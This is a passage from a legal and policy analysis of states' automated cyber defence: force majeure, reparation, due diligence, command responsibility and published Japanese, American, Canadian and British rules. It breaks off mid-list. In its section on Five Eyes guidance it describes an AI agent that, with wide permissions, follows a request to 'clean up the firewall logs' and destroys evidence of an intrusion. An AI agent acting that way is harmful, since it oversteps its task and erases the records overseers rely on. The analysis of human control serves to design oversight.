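A state might instead blame a malfunction and plead force majeure. This excuse applies under Article 23 only if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, makes it materially impossible to perform the obligation. The plea fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct or if the state assumed the risk of it.

*Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* (Albader, 2023) considers whether a state can plead force majeure when an autonomous weapon malfunctions or hackers take it over, and concludes that the plea always fails. Albader argues that malfunctions are foreseeable, citing a semi-autonomous weapon that killed and wounded South African soldiers in 2007. She also argues that the state chose to deploy the weapon, so it cannot claim that the result was beyond its control,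 and that it assumed the risk by deploying something that nobody can make completely secure.

A case supports Albader's view that an accident alone is no excuse. In 1906 French officers at firing practice accidentally killed an American on a passing ship, and France had to pay. But her argument from the state's choice to deploy the system would rule out too many excuses. A state also chooses to fly bombers, and she reports that the Commission was prepared to excuse an aircraft in distress for accidentally releasing its bombs.

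Albader's point about assumed risk is also doubtful. The Commission's commentary requires a state to assume the risk unequivocally and towards the states to which it owes the obligation. States did this in the treaty on damage from space objects, which she cites as a parallel. They have not done so for software, and switching on a program does not amount to assuming the risk in this way.

The better reason to reject most such pleas is that the cause lies within the state's own system. A bug in the ministry's code, or a false alarm of a kind its engineers had already measured, is due to the ministry's own conduct, unlike a storm that disables an aircraft. The plea might succeed if an earthquake destroyed the control room and officials could not end a response that had been lawful when it began. Even then, the affected state could ask why the response had no time limit.

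Suppose an intruder takes control of the ministry's management tool and uses it to wipe computers in state C. The attack is probably not the act of the ministry's state, because the intruder is neither an organ of that state nor following its instructions. Albader would still hold the state responsible, because hacking is a known risk of deploying such systems. Even if the attack is not its act, the state may have to answer to C for failing to stop its own machines from doing harm.

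### Stopping, reparation and countermeasures

A state that has no excuse must end the wrongful act and, if circumstances require it, offer assurances that the act will not recur. Ending one automatic response may not be enough, because the same rule could trigger another the next night. The ministry would then have to suspend or rewrite the rule.

The state must also make full reparation for the injury. It should first restore what it can, for example by restarting the server and recovering the data from a backup. It owes compensation for losses that remain, such as the cost of new hardware and a clinic's missed income. For harm that money cannot repair, it owes satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement of the breach or an apology. Acknowledging the breach may be harder than paying compensation for a government that has kept its automated defence secret. If the injured state's own negligence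 contributed to the damage, the amount due may be lower.

Article 27 leaves open whether a state that relies on a valid excuse must still compensate others for material loss. If the ministry successfully pleads necessity for shutting down a server in C, it has not wronged C, but C can still argue that the ministry should compensate the hosting company.

A state that the system has wrongly hit may also take countermeasures, subject to the usual conditions. It may do so even if the ministry's state stops quickly, because that state still owes reparation. C has the same right if the attackers merely rented a server there and the ministry disabled it without a valid excuse towards C.

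In practice, states rarely face legal consequences or pay compensation for unlawful cyber operations. Nayak and colleagues found both to be close to absent across the eleven documented operations they examined. They also observe that no state has been held accountable for NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. A defender should not count on the same impunity, because attackers work to hide their origin, whereas a ministry's automatic response may come from its own government addresses.

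The rules can apply very differently to two mistakes by the ministry's system. In the first, a false alarm causes the system to block a range of addresses, and an ambulance service in a neighbouring country loses a data link that runs through the defended network. In the second, criminals use a server in B to attack the power grid, and the system wrongly attributes the attack to B's government and permanently disables the server.

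| | Wrongful block at home | Hack-back against the wrong state |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | Probably none, unless a treaty protects the link or the neighbour treats the outage as a breach of its sovereignty | Breach of B's sovereignty on most views, and a use of force if the physical damage is serious enough |
| Excuse | Necessity fails, because the alarm was false and there was no peril | The countermeasure fails unless B itself did wrong; necessity might succeed if nothing else could have saved the grid |
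| Remedy | Lift the block and correct the rule; compensation is due only if there was a breach | Replace the server, pay for the losses and suspend the rule; B may take countermeasures to obtain this |

Necessity might excuse the hack-back because the system targeted the right server, although it attributed the attack to the wrong government. If the server had played no part in the attack, that excuse would fail too. The block is easier to defend, but the ministry may still have a duty to report it. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, lets a state suspend international services but requires it to notify the other members immediately. A large enough block might count as a suspension.

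### When acting too slowly breaches a duty

A state can also break the law by doing too little. Due diligence is a state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. The International Court of Justice applied it in the *Corfu Channel* case, after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. The Court held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. Albanian lookouts had reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion, which left enough time for a warning. The Court ordered Albania to pay £843,947.

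Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. France, the Netherlands, Finland, Germany, Japan and Norway stated between 2019 and 2021 that it does, and the African Union took the same view in a common position in 2024. Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States have expressed doubt. The United Kingdom argued in 2021 that states had described the duty at the UN as a non-binding norm, so there was not yet enough practice to support a specific rule. Many other states have not taken a position.

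Where the duty applies, a state must take feasible measures once it knows, or on many views should know, that someone is using computers on its territory to do serious harm abroad. The duty does not require those measures to succeed. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts rejected a general requirement to monitor networks for such activity. A state therefore does not breach the duty merely because an attack finished within seconds, before anyone could have known about it.

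The duty could plausibly favour automation in some cases. Suppose an intruder takes over a government server and uses it to destroy data in C. The ministry's detector raises an alarm that nobody reads all weekend, although the system could have isolated the server in a second. C can argue that the ministry should have known and that isolation was feasible. As automatic isolation becomes cheaper and more common, a state that leaves it switched off will find it harder to claim that it did what it could.

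Even so, due diligence lets the state choose its method. An analyst on a weekend shift could also have isolated the server, so automation becomes necessary only if no practical staffing arrangement would be fast enough. The measures that due diligence might require, such as isolating a government server or ordering a provider to disconnect a customer, take effect within the state's own territory. It does not permit a state to enter a computer in another country.

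A state's duties to its own population are similar. Human rights treaties can require it to take reasonable steps against a known and immediate danger to life, and in war it must take feasible precautions to protect its civilians from attack. A government that left its hospitals' networks undefended might breach these duties, but blocking, isolation and backups would usually be enough to meet them.

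### Commanders and the responsibility gap

A state can be responsible for an unlawful act even if nobody had the guilty mind that a war crime conviction usually requires. If software attacks a hospital and nobody intended or knew that it would, there may be nobody to convict. Lawyers call this the responsibility gap. It mainly concerns armed conflict, because a peacetime hack-back is not ordinarily an international crime. The person who ordered the hack-back may still have broken the domestic law of the country where the targeted server is located.

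*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) proposes filling part of the gap by extending command responsibility, the doctrine that makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. To be liable under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a commander must have had effective control, known or had reason to discover what was happening, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. The paper treats the weapon as the subordinate because, like a soldier, it operates within a system of orders, supervision and correction.

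On this account, a commander has effective control over software if he can limit its targets, follow its reports and stop it. His control is doubtful when the software works inside a closed network or acts too fast for anyone to intervene. He has no effective control if the software pursues a goal outside the framework of command.

Commanders could not plead technical ignorance or simply trust what the software reported. If the software had mistaken a civilian network for a military one in an exercise, they should have known that it might do so again. They would have to test it, restrict where and how long it operates, and withdraw it if they could not correct a fault. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a commander might have to warn the enemy if a faulty weapon was already inside the enemy's network and could not be recalled. Programmers would be liable only in exceptional cases where they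 shared control of the weapon with the commander.

One objection is that software cannot commit a crime, so the commander has no subordinate's crime to prevent. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that a wrongful act is enough, because the law punishes commanders for neglecting their own duty. Their reading fits the purpose of the doctrine, but Article 28 refers to crimes committed by forces, and Article 22 of the same treaty requires judges to interpret the definition of a crime strictly and not extend it by analogy. A court could therefore reasonably refuse to treat a program as a soldier.

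*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) raises a difficulty about a commander's knowledge. In the *Blaškić* case, appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected a negligence standard and required information that had actually put the commander on notice. Article 28 of the Rome Statute is broader, but software acting at machine speed may give no warning before it causes harm. An earlier test in which the system attacked hospital traffic would still put a commander on notice, but a general awareness that software makes mistakes probably would not.

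The requirement of effective control leaves a more serious gap. Buchan and Tsagourias say that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon he cannot control or has not tested. But they also say that a commander who lacks effective control falls outside the doctrine, so an officer who recklessly released an uncontrollable program might have a better defence than one who supervised a controllable program badly. It would also be difficult to convict the reckless officer of committing the crime himself because, as they note, recklessness does not meet the International Criminal Court's general mental requirement.

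In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, Jain (2021) thinks the gap is smaller in practice than in theory. Finding the person behind a cyber attack is hard, but he argues that courts apply "beyond reasonable doubt" less strictly than its reputation suggests. He cites research in which American juries often convicted when they thought the probability of guilt was only 50–75%. He does not propose lowering the standard, and the finding raises concerns about wrongful convictions more than it solves the problem of proof.

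Jain's stronger answer is to enforce humanitarian law against the warring party itself where nobody can be convicted. If that party is a state, this avoids the problem of the guilty mind, because Article 4 does not require one. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", which Nayak and colleagues discuss, would also make states responsible for the harm that autonomous weapons cause. Either approach could compensate the hospital, but the money would come from the treasury. An officer who switched on a badly tested system might therefore lose nothing unless domestic law also punished reckless deployment.

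## What governments already allow to run without approval

Governments already let software act alone on their own networks on a very large scale. In 2015 the US Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to provide federal agencies with a system that detects and stops dangerous traffic. Since 2017 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has offered public bodies a service that blocks connections to domains known to be malicious. Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), has reported that its automated defences block more than six billion hostile actions a day on government networks.

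In Canada, people approve the programme as a whole because no official could approve six billion blocks individually. The defence minister authorises the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), for up to a year at a time, to collect traffic from federal networks in order to protect them. An independent commissioner, a retired judge, must approve the authorisation before it takes effect.

A ministry therefore has many precedents for automating blocking at home but far fewer for acting on a machine abroad. Japan, the United States and Canada have adopted rules for such action, and the published ones generally require a named person's approval. They differ on how far in advance that person may approve an action and on what happens when there is no time to ask.

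### Japan's power to enter and neutralise servers

In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed two laws on what the government calls active cyber defence. One governs the collection of communications data. The other lets the police and the Self-Defence Forces, Japan's military, enter a server that is taking part in an attack and make it harmless.

Japan's National Cybersecurity Office (2025) explains in its overview of the two laws that an officer logs in to the server remotely, for example through a flaw in it, and checks which programs are running. The officer then stops or deletes the attack program, or changes the settings to lock the attacker out. Most of these servers will probably be abroad, since more than 99% of the attack-related traffic that Japanese police observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses.

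Only officers whom the head of the National Police Agency has designated may use the power. They must have detected traffic or programs used, or suspected of being used, in an attack, and the need must be urgent because serious harm to life, body or property could otherwise follow. The officers can order the server's operator to fix the problem, or they can fix it themselves.

In Japan, an independent commission must approve each measure beforehand. The prime minister appoints its chair and four members with the consent of both houses of parliament. The chair is Hiroko Kondo, a former head of the Sapporo High Court, according to Kyodo News' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*.

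Under the bill that the Japanese cabinet submitted in February 2025, police dealing with a server abroad must also consult the foreign minister, who checks that the measure stays within international law. The same duty applies whenever there are no good grounds for believing that the machine is in Japan, so a machine in an unknown location counts as foreign. This is a sensible default for an automated system too.

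If there is no time to ask the commission, the officer may act first and notify it promptly afterwards. One example in the bill is attack traffic that is already on its way to an important computer and could seriously disrupt it. The commission then checks whether the officer acted properly and can recommend that the police make changes.

This exception covers the commission's approval but not the consultation with the foreign minister, which is among the things the commission checks afterwards under the bill. An emergency measure against a foreign server therefore still requires consultation between two parts of the government first, and that cannot happen within a second.

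Officials might be able to consult Japan's foreign minister before an attack. Guidelines that the National Security Council adopted in December 2025 describe the typical case as a campaign in which a particular attacker repeatedly targets certain organisations with the same methods. The Council then deliberates on a response policy, and the foreign minister could consider the likely measures at that stage. However, the bill does not settle whether one consultation can cover a whole series of servers.

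The prime minister can also order the military to act jointly with the police. The attack must be highly organised, come from abroad and be likely to cause a disruption that seriously endangers national security. The response must require technology or information that the military has, and the commission that supervises the police must request or agree to the order. Under the bill, the order must specify the attack, the computers to be protected, the permitted measures and the period. The prime minister must end it early if it is no longer needed.

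Such an order looks much like a standing authorisation, except that officers carry it out instead of software. The officers still need the oversight commission's approval for their measures, with the same exception for urgent cases. A drafter could copy the list of what the order must specify.

### Japan's legal basis and its use of automation

If entering a foreign server breaches sovereignty, the Japanese government intends to rely on grounds such as necessity, according to the National Cybersecurity Office. Necessity is the plea that leaves the fewest decisions to software, so the layers of approval suit it. A fraud that threatened one company with heavy losses might count as serious harm to property under the police law, but it would hardly put an essential interest of Japan in grave peril, as necessity requires. The foreign minister has to catch such cases when checking the operation.

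Yamaguchi (2025), a researcher at the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, thinks countermeasures could also justify some of these operations. He recommends preparing graded responses to different kinds of attack and testing each measure beforehand so that its effects stay within the intended limits. He also recommends that the government publish some information about its operations to persuade other states that they were lawful. All three suggestions would be just as useful for a system that acts automatically, and the testing would matter more.

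The law on communications data requires software to sort the internet traffic that the government collects. The software must pick out technical data connected with an attack, such as addresses and commands, and erase the rest immediately. No person may see the traffic before software has sorted it, which protects privacy by keeping officials from reading messages they have no reason to read.

The National Cybersecurity Office mentions no comparable automation for neutralising servers. The bill gives that power to an officer who has found that the need is urgent. The officer could presumably use a script to delete malware from fifty servers after making that finding, but a program that made the finding itself would be hard to reconcile with the bill's wording.

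The laws required the neutralisation powers to begin within 18 months of 23 May 2025, and most of the rules on communications data within 30 months. The cabinet later chose 1 October 2026 for the neutralisation powers, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026). That day, Jiji Press confirmed the start and gave autumn 2027 as the start date for using communications data. The oversight commission was to begin work on 1 April 2026, according to Kyodo News' *Japan to enforce cyber measures to neutralize hostile servers*.

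Japan will probably also produce unusually good evidence of what happens in practice, because the commission must tell parliament how often the police and military asked for approval, how often it agreed, and how often they acted first and notified it later. If the last number is large, the police and military will be routinely using an exception meant for urgent cases.

### American rules from 2012 to 2018

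President Obama signed the secret Presidential Policy Directive 20 in October 2012, and Edward Snowden leaked it the following year. The directive distinguished network defence, which a network's owner carries out or consents to, from defensive operations with effects outside government networks. The president had to approve any cyber operation reasonably likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States. The government was normally supposed to get the consent of the country where it expected an operation to have effects.

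In an emergency, the defence secretary, or another department head with the necessary powers, could act without the president's approval if there was no time to obtain it. The action had to be necessary in self-defence, to prevent imminent loss of life or lasting damage to vital national functions. It was allowed only if network defence and law enforcement were inadequate or too slow. It also had to be non-lethal, limited in scale and duration, and unlikely to have significant consequences.

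These conditions are still a good checklist for a drafter, and several resemble the tests for necessity and self-defence. But a department head had to decide whether they were met, so the exception saved only the time needed to reach the president, perhaps hours. It would not have helped in an attack that was over in seconds.

In 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which is classified. Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a 2020 speech that it allowed the president to delegate well-defined authorities to the defence secretary for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of those authorities covers software that responds by itself.

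Congress added a published rule the same year. If the president and defence secretary determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyber attacks, they may authorise US Cyber Command to take proportional action in foreign networks. Like the Japanese guidelines, this law lets leaders judge a campaign once and leave individual operations to others. It also fits the international law on countermeasures fairly well, because the leaders have already attributed the campaign to a state.

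According to press reports, US Cyber Command used its new freedom during the November 2018 elections to cut off internet access at a Russian company in St Petersburg that spread political propaganda online. People planned that operation in advance, so it is evidence of delegation rather than automation.

The Pentagon's published directive on autonomous weapons excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, in both the original and the 2023 version. The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts from review some systems that defend a base or a ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, if an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets.

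That exemption is the closest military parallel to automated cyber defence. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles can act alone because it fires near the ship, at an object that is plainly attacking it. Blocking hostile traffic at the network's edge is similar in both respects. Disabling a server in another country is different, since the server may belong to someone uninvolved and have been taken over by the attacker.

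### The 2026 American programme for private companies

The most recent American rules are in the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum that sets up a programme under which vetted companies may act against foreign criminal groups. President Trump signed it on 12 August 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). The memorandum has a classified annex, so the published text may not contain all the rules.

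The companies may conduct surveillance operations, in which they secretly enter computers to collect information, and effects operations, in which they manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems or data. The programme's directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must approve every operation in writing before it starts. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

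The published text contains no exception for emergencies. A company that discovers an imminent attack on American critical infrastructure must notify the government immediately, but this does not entitle it to strike first. If a company finds that an operation has gone beyond its approved limits, for instance by hitting a computer in the United States, it must stop and report it. The government may require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

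The memorandum mentions automation once, directing the programme's managers to use it to "streamline Program elements wherever appropriate". They could shorten the wait for approval by using software to check application forms or compare target lists. The published text does not allow software to replace the directors' signatures.

The provision that deserves the most caution tells officials to assume that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor wholly run by one, unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This assumption helps them decide quickly whether the programme covers a target, but it does not change other states' rights. If the group turns out to be a unit of another state's intelligence service, the United States will have acted against that state without having decided to.

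If the group really is criminal and B has no part in its crimes, the United States still cannot justify entering a server in B as a countermeasure unless B has breached a duty of its own. The companies act under government direction, so their operations will probably count as acts of the United States. The memorandum requires operations to comply with international obligations and the Justice Department to review those that involve such obligations, but it does not name a legal ground for entering computers abroad.

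*Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026), a Center for European Policy Analysis article by the former head of Italy's cyber security agency, proposes building on the memorandum. It describes the American programme as covering only surveillance, which understates the programme's scope. Under the proposal, governments would approve certain defensive actions in advance, so that software could block connections, cancel credentials, isolate systems and redirect traffic almost instantly. Companies that host an AI agent could likewise suspend it or cut off its access on systems they control. Entering the infrastructure of an adversary or a third country would still need government authorisation.

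Baldoni draws the line between what may run without approval and what may not close to the boundary of the defended network. He argues from the political principle that authority should remain public while companies supply the technology. His proposal would not change what the law permits at home, where owners can already do most of these things. Its main benefit would be settling in advance who may act, so that a cloud provider does not lose an hour asking for permission.

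### Canada's authorisations for a class of operations

Canada comes closest to allowing standing approval for action abroad. Under a 2019 statute, the Communications Security Establishment may carry out defensive cyber operations to protect federal networks and others that the government designated as important. The defence minister can authorise these operations for up to a year after consulting the foreign minister. The foreign minister must request or agree to any authorisation for active operations, which serve wider purposes such as disrupting a foreign terrorist group.

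Canada's defence minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that the activities are reasonable and proportionate, and that the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) could not reasonably achieve the aim by other means. CSE may not direct the activities at Canadians or at infrastructure in Canada. It also may not cause death or bodily harm, either intentionally or through criminal negligence.

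The statute has an emergency procedure that lets the minister authorise intelligence collection and network protection for up to five days without the independent commissioner's approval. The procedure does not cover defensive operations because they do not need the commissioner's approval. If an attack falls within an existing authorisation, CSE can respond without returning to the minister.

This arrangement could allow software to act by itself. The minister approves activities rather than each use of them, and the statute does not require a person to carry out each step. A minister could in principle authorise CSE to disable a certain kind of hostile server automatically. That would satisfy Canadian law if the conditions were met, but it might not satisfy the international rules on attribution or harm to third states. The statute permits activities "despite" foreign law, but it cannot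 release Canada from its international obligations to the state that owns or hosts the server.

A government that approves a class of operations may define the class too vaguely. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency examined the early authorisations and found that CSE's applications did not give ministers enough detail to understand the scope of what they were approving. The authorisations also did not define the techniques and targets precisely. The agency criticised the lack of a clear framework for assessing Canada's obligations under international law. Software operating under a vague authorisation will apply whatever thresholds its programmers chose, rather than noticing the problem and asking for advice as an official can.

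Canada has used these powers. Since 2019 it has neutralised attackers' servers abroad to stop them from stealing information from government networks, according to Japan's National Cybersecurity Office. CSE publishes the number of authorisations it receives but few details of the operations, so the public record does not show how much of the work is automatic.

The Japanese overview also cites a 2024 American operation against Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States links to the Chinese state. The FBI removed the group's malware from hundreds of hijacked routers. But it had court warrants and acted only on machines in the United States, as in its later operation against PlugX, so the operation is a poor precedent for entering machines in other countries.

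### Britain's proposed Cyber Shield

Britain may soon use much more capable software for cyber defence. Professional Security, a British trade magazine, reports that the NCSC has proposed a national "Cyber Shield" in which "red" AI agents would search systems for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend them in real time. As reported, this is still a vision rather than an operating rule. The article does not specify what a blue agent could do without permission from the hospital or company whose system it defends.

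The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to enter or impair a computer without authority. If a hospital installs a blue agent and agrees that it may isolate infected machines, the agent has authority to do so. The hospital's agreement does not allow the agent to enter a supplier's network to remove the source of the infection. For that, the government would need the supplier's consent or a legal power.

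Consent given in advance would have to be specific. A hospital might let the agent isolate an office computer but want a doctor to decide whether to isolate the machine that displays scans during an operation. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, which sells products in this field, told Professional Security that a wrong defensive action in a medical or industrial system can be as disruptive as the attack. He supports the proposal but wants strong safeguards on responses and clear accountability for automated decisions.

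### Guidance on AI agents

The NCSC has also co-written much more cautious guidance on agentic AI with the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems.

A national shield of blue agents seems to conflict with that advice, because defending a power grid in real time is risky and requires access to critical systems. The NCSC could resolve the conflict by giving agents narrow permissions or by waiting until the technology improves. The guidance is not binding, and it mainly covers agents built on large language models, so operators can follow it without switching off ordinary firewalls.

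Its examples of failure are more useful to a drafter than its general advice. In one, an organisation lets an agent install security patches on all its devices and gives it wide permission to change files. Someone outside the IT department asks the agent to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, and so destroys the evidence of any intrusion.

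If a system checks permissions only when it starts up, an attacker who captures one component can keep using an approval that the system should have checked again. Software could also act on a government authorisation that has since been withdrawn. For example, if a minister withdraws permission at noon to act against a server, but the software last checked at nine, it may disable the server at one o'clock without authority. The software should therefore confirm that its authorisation is still valid immediately before each action.

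The guidance also warns that when an attacker misuses a trusted agent, the logs may look legitimate. After a wrongful response abroad, a government would rely on those logs to explain to the other state what happened, so it needs a record that the agent cannot write or alter.

### Declarations on military AI

More than fifty states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Under the declaration, states should give military AI explicit, well-defined uses, ensure that personnel use it with appropriate care, and have senior officials oversee applications with serious consequences. They should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not require a human to make the final decision to fire a weapon, although Breaking Defense's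 *Aussies grappling with AI's role in cyber threat decision making* says it does.

These conditions are reasonable for an automated hack-back, but they do not settle whether one is permissible. The declaration is not legally binding, and it would not apply to a system that a civilian ministry runs. International summits on military AI have produced similar texts, including a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024. At the summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not sign.

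### Published positions on automated responses abroad

Haataja surveyed the field in 2024 and found few government policies on autonomous cyber systems. Many states have since explained how they interpret sovereignty or countermeasures in cyberspace, but they usually discuss what a state may do without addressing whether software may decide to do it. France comes closer to answering that question. It treats invoking the plea of necessity as a political decision made case by case, which would rule out invoking it purely automatically.

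Peter Anstee, who works on cyber security policy at Australia's Department of Home Affairs, told a conference in Canberra that the government was "currently grappling" with whether a human decision can be fast enough. He said his department's approach was always to have a decision-maker in the chain that leads to the use of a weapon. He did not think cyber operations were yet too fast for anyone to intervene, except perhaps where lives were at risk. According to Breaking Defense, he said the thresholds for such situations were not yet properly defined.

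Anstee's remarks identify the most important case, an attack that may kill people before an official can respond. They also suggest that at least one capable government has not decided how to handle that case, though they are not a formal statement of Australia's legal position. At the same event Shiri Krebs, a law professor who advises Australia's foreign ministry, argued that what a person can do matters more than whether they are present. Intelligence analysts she had interviewed feared losing their skills as AI took over the collection and analysis of data. A government that keeps officials involved in these decisions will therefore also have to make sure they maintain their skills.

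None of the published Japanese, American or Canadian rules expressly lets software decide by itself to enter a foreign computer. That omission is not a ban, and classified rules may allow it. But a ministry could cite several public precedents from these governments for having leaders approve a response to a known campaign in advance, and none for leaving the decision to software.

| Rule | Actions covered | Who approves | In an emergency | Automation | Known practice |
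|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2025 laws | Entering and neutralising attacking servers at home or abroad | Independent commission; prior consultation with the foreign minister for servers abroad | Act first and notify the commission; the consultation still applies | Required for sorting communications data; no provision for neutralisation in the official overview | Powers in force since 1 October 2026; the commission must report figures to parliament |
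| United States, 2012 directive (replaced) | Cyber operations, including defensive ones outside government networks | The president, if significant consequences were likely | Department heads could act under strict conditions | Approval depended on consequences, whatever the tool | Mostly secret |
| United States, 2018 memorandum | Military cyber operations | The defence secretary, under delegated authority | Classified | Classified | Press reports of planned operations, such as the one in St Petersburg |
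| United States, 2026 memorandum | Company operations against foreign criminal groups | Two programme directors, in writing, for every operation | Notify the government; no published exception | Only to streamline the programme | The memorandum requires a first status report within 180 days |
| Canada, 2019 statute | Defensive operations abroad | The defence minister, for up to a year, after consulting the foreign minister | No separate procedure; CSE can act under an existing authorisation | No express rule | Action against foreign servers since 2019, with few public details |
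| Britain, Cyber Shield | Finding weaknesses and defending systems in real time | Not specified in the reported proposal | Not specified in the reported proposal | Central to the proposal | A proposal; the NCSC's existing service already blocks malicious internet names |
| Five Eyes guidance | Any organisation's use of AI agents | The organisation itself | No power to act | Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks only | Advice, which organisations may ignore |
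| 2023 declaration on military AI | Military uses of AI | Senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences | States should be able to deactivate a system | Permitted with safeguards | A political commitment without enforcement |

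## Writing the standing authorisation

The rules that Japan, the United States and Canada have published give the ministry some wording to borrow, but they do not set out how to get from a particular defensive action to a level of human control. The ministry's drafters can do this by asking six questions about each action the system is able to take:

1. Where does the action take effect? The drafters list every machine it can change and the state in which each machine stands. They treat a machine in an unknown place as foreign.
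2. What makes it lawful? They write down which obligations the action might breach, including domestic ones, and which excuse the state would rely on. If they find no lawful ground, they forbid the action.
3. Which conditions need live judgement? For each condition of the legal ground, they record whether officials have already settled it, whether software can measure it, or whether someone must judge it during the attack.
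4. How much time is there? They compare the slowest realistic human decision with the earliest serious harm.
5. How often will it go wrong? They estimate the number of wrong actions a year and identify who would suffer from them.
6. Can the system undo it? Engineers test the reversal and time it.

The answers lead to one of four results. The software may act alone if nobody has to make a live judgement, the expected errors are tolerable and the system can undo its action. If there is some doubt about whether the errors are tolerable or the action can be undone, a person should be on the loop, with enough time to object. If any condition needs live judgement, a person must be in the loop. If a person must judge but has no time to, the system does not take the action, and the ministry looks for a faster measure at home.

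Drafters should keep to this order. If they start with how much time there is to act, every urgent action will seem to need automation, and they will be tempted to look for a legal ground that justifies it.

Drafters also need to consider how often a rule errs together with whether its errors can be reversed. If one rule wrongly isolates an office computer twice a month, for ten minutes each time, the office loses four hours of work a year. Another rule that wrongly erases a server once in ten years errs 240 times less often, but if the server held a clinic's only copy of its records, nobody can undo the mistake. Under the Five Eyes guidance on AI agents, as quoted by ASIS International, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment" before efficiency. Drafters should read "reversibility" strictly, because restoring a system does not undo what happened while it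 was down. A server may restart perfectly after ten minutes, but an ambulance may have gone to the wrong address in the meantime.

Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the same agencies want human approval for "high-impact actions". The six questions help define that phrase, since an action can be high-impact because of the law it may break as well as the damage it may do.

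### Grading the risk of a defensive action

In September 2026 Britain's NCSC published a method that helps with the last two questions. *One does not simply defend agentically*, a blog post by Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, opens with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. A defender who wants to take a server offline needs the agreement of everyone whose work depends on it, whereas an attacker needs a working exploit.

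ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Chismon therefore advises defenders to estimate how risky each defensive action is and automate the least risky ones, rather than copy the way attackers use AI agents and risk breaking their own systems. The least risky actions are often tasks in which the software advises a person and changes nothing itself. The ministry might rate writing a summary of an alert as least risky, blocking one address as somewhat riskier, and shutting down its payroll server as among the riskiest.

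Automating the safest tasks may save the least time. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a working system offline can still take an hour (Help Net Security, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, 2026). Advice from software can shorten that delay, though not eliminate it, if it comes with the evidence an official would otherwise have to collect.

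Chismon also acknowledges that defenders need a way to prove with certainty, not just high probability, that an action they have graded as low-risk really is low-risk, and that nobody has found one. Suppose the ministry wants its system to close every network route that clients do not use. Closing an unused route harms nobody, but the ministry has to know that the route is unused. Chismon's two research questions are whether AI could analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows all the routes by which its clients connect, and whether AI could take a program apart and establish every network call the program could ever make.

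The second approach is more promising, because logs record only what happened while someone was keeping them. If a hospital connects to the ministry by a backup line only when its main line fails, three months of logs may not show the backup. An analysis of the hospital's program could reveal that line before anyone had used it. Engineers can settle such questions for many simple programs, but it is a standard result in computer science that no method can settle them for every possible program. Programs that download their instructions from elsewhere are particularly hard to analyse.

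The ministry can offer neither kind of proof that shutting down a server abroad is low-risk, because it has no complete logs of who connects to the server and no copy of the programs on it. Also, as ITPro describes it, the method grades actions by their harm to the organisation's own work. Entering a foreign server may do no harm to the ministry's work and still breach another state's sovereignty. The grading is therefore most useful for sorting actions already judged lawful.

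In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs proposes that organisations approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, provided that every machine has a clear owner and engineers have tested how to roll the action back. A person would still have to approve anything with broad or uncertain effects. This is one vendor's opinion, but it matches the NCSC's diagnosis, because organisations would settle the political argument before an attack starts.

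### Setting limits and enforcing them

Yazdinejad and colleagues propose a structure for the rule. Its first part is an "autonomy envelope", a written list of the actions the system may take without approval. The envelope also specifies the equipment the system may never alter, the time limit on each action, and a fallback for when a sensor fails or confidence drops. In a power grid, the system might be allowed to isolate parts of the data network but never to change the settings of a protection relay, the device that cuts the current when a line is overloaded.

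The second part is an escalation threshold. The system must ask a person, or fall back to a mode with fewer powers, if any one of four limits is passed:

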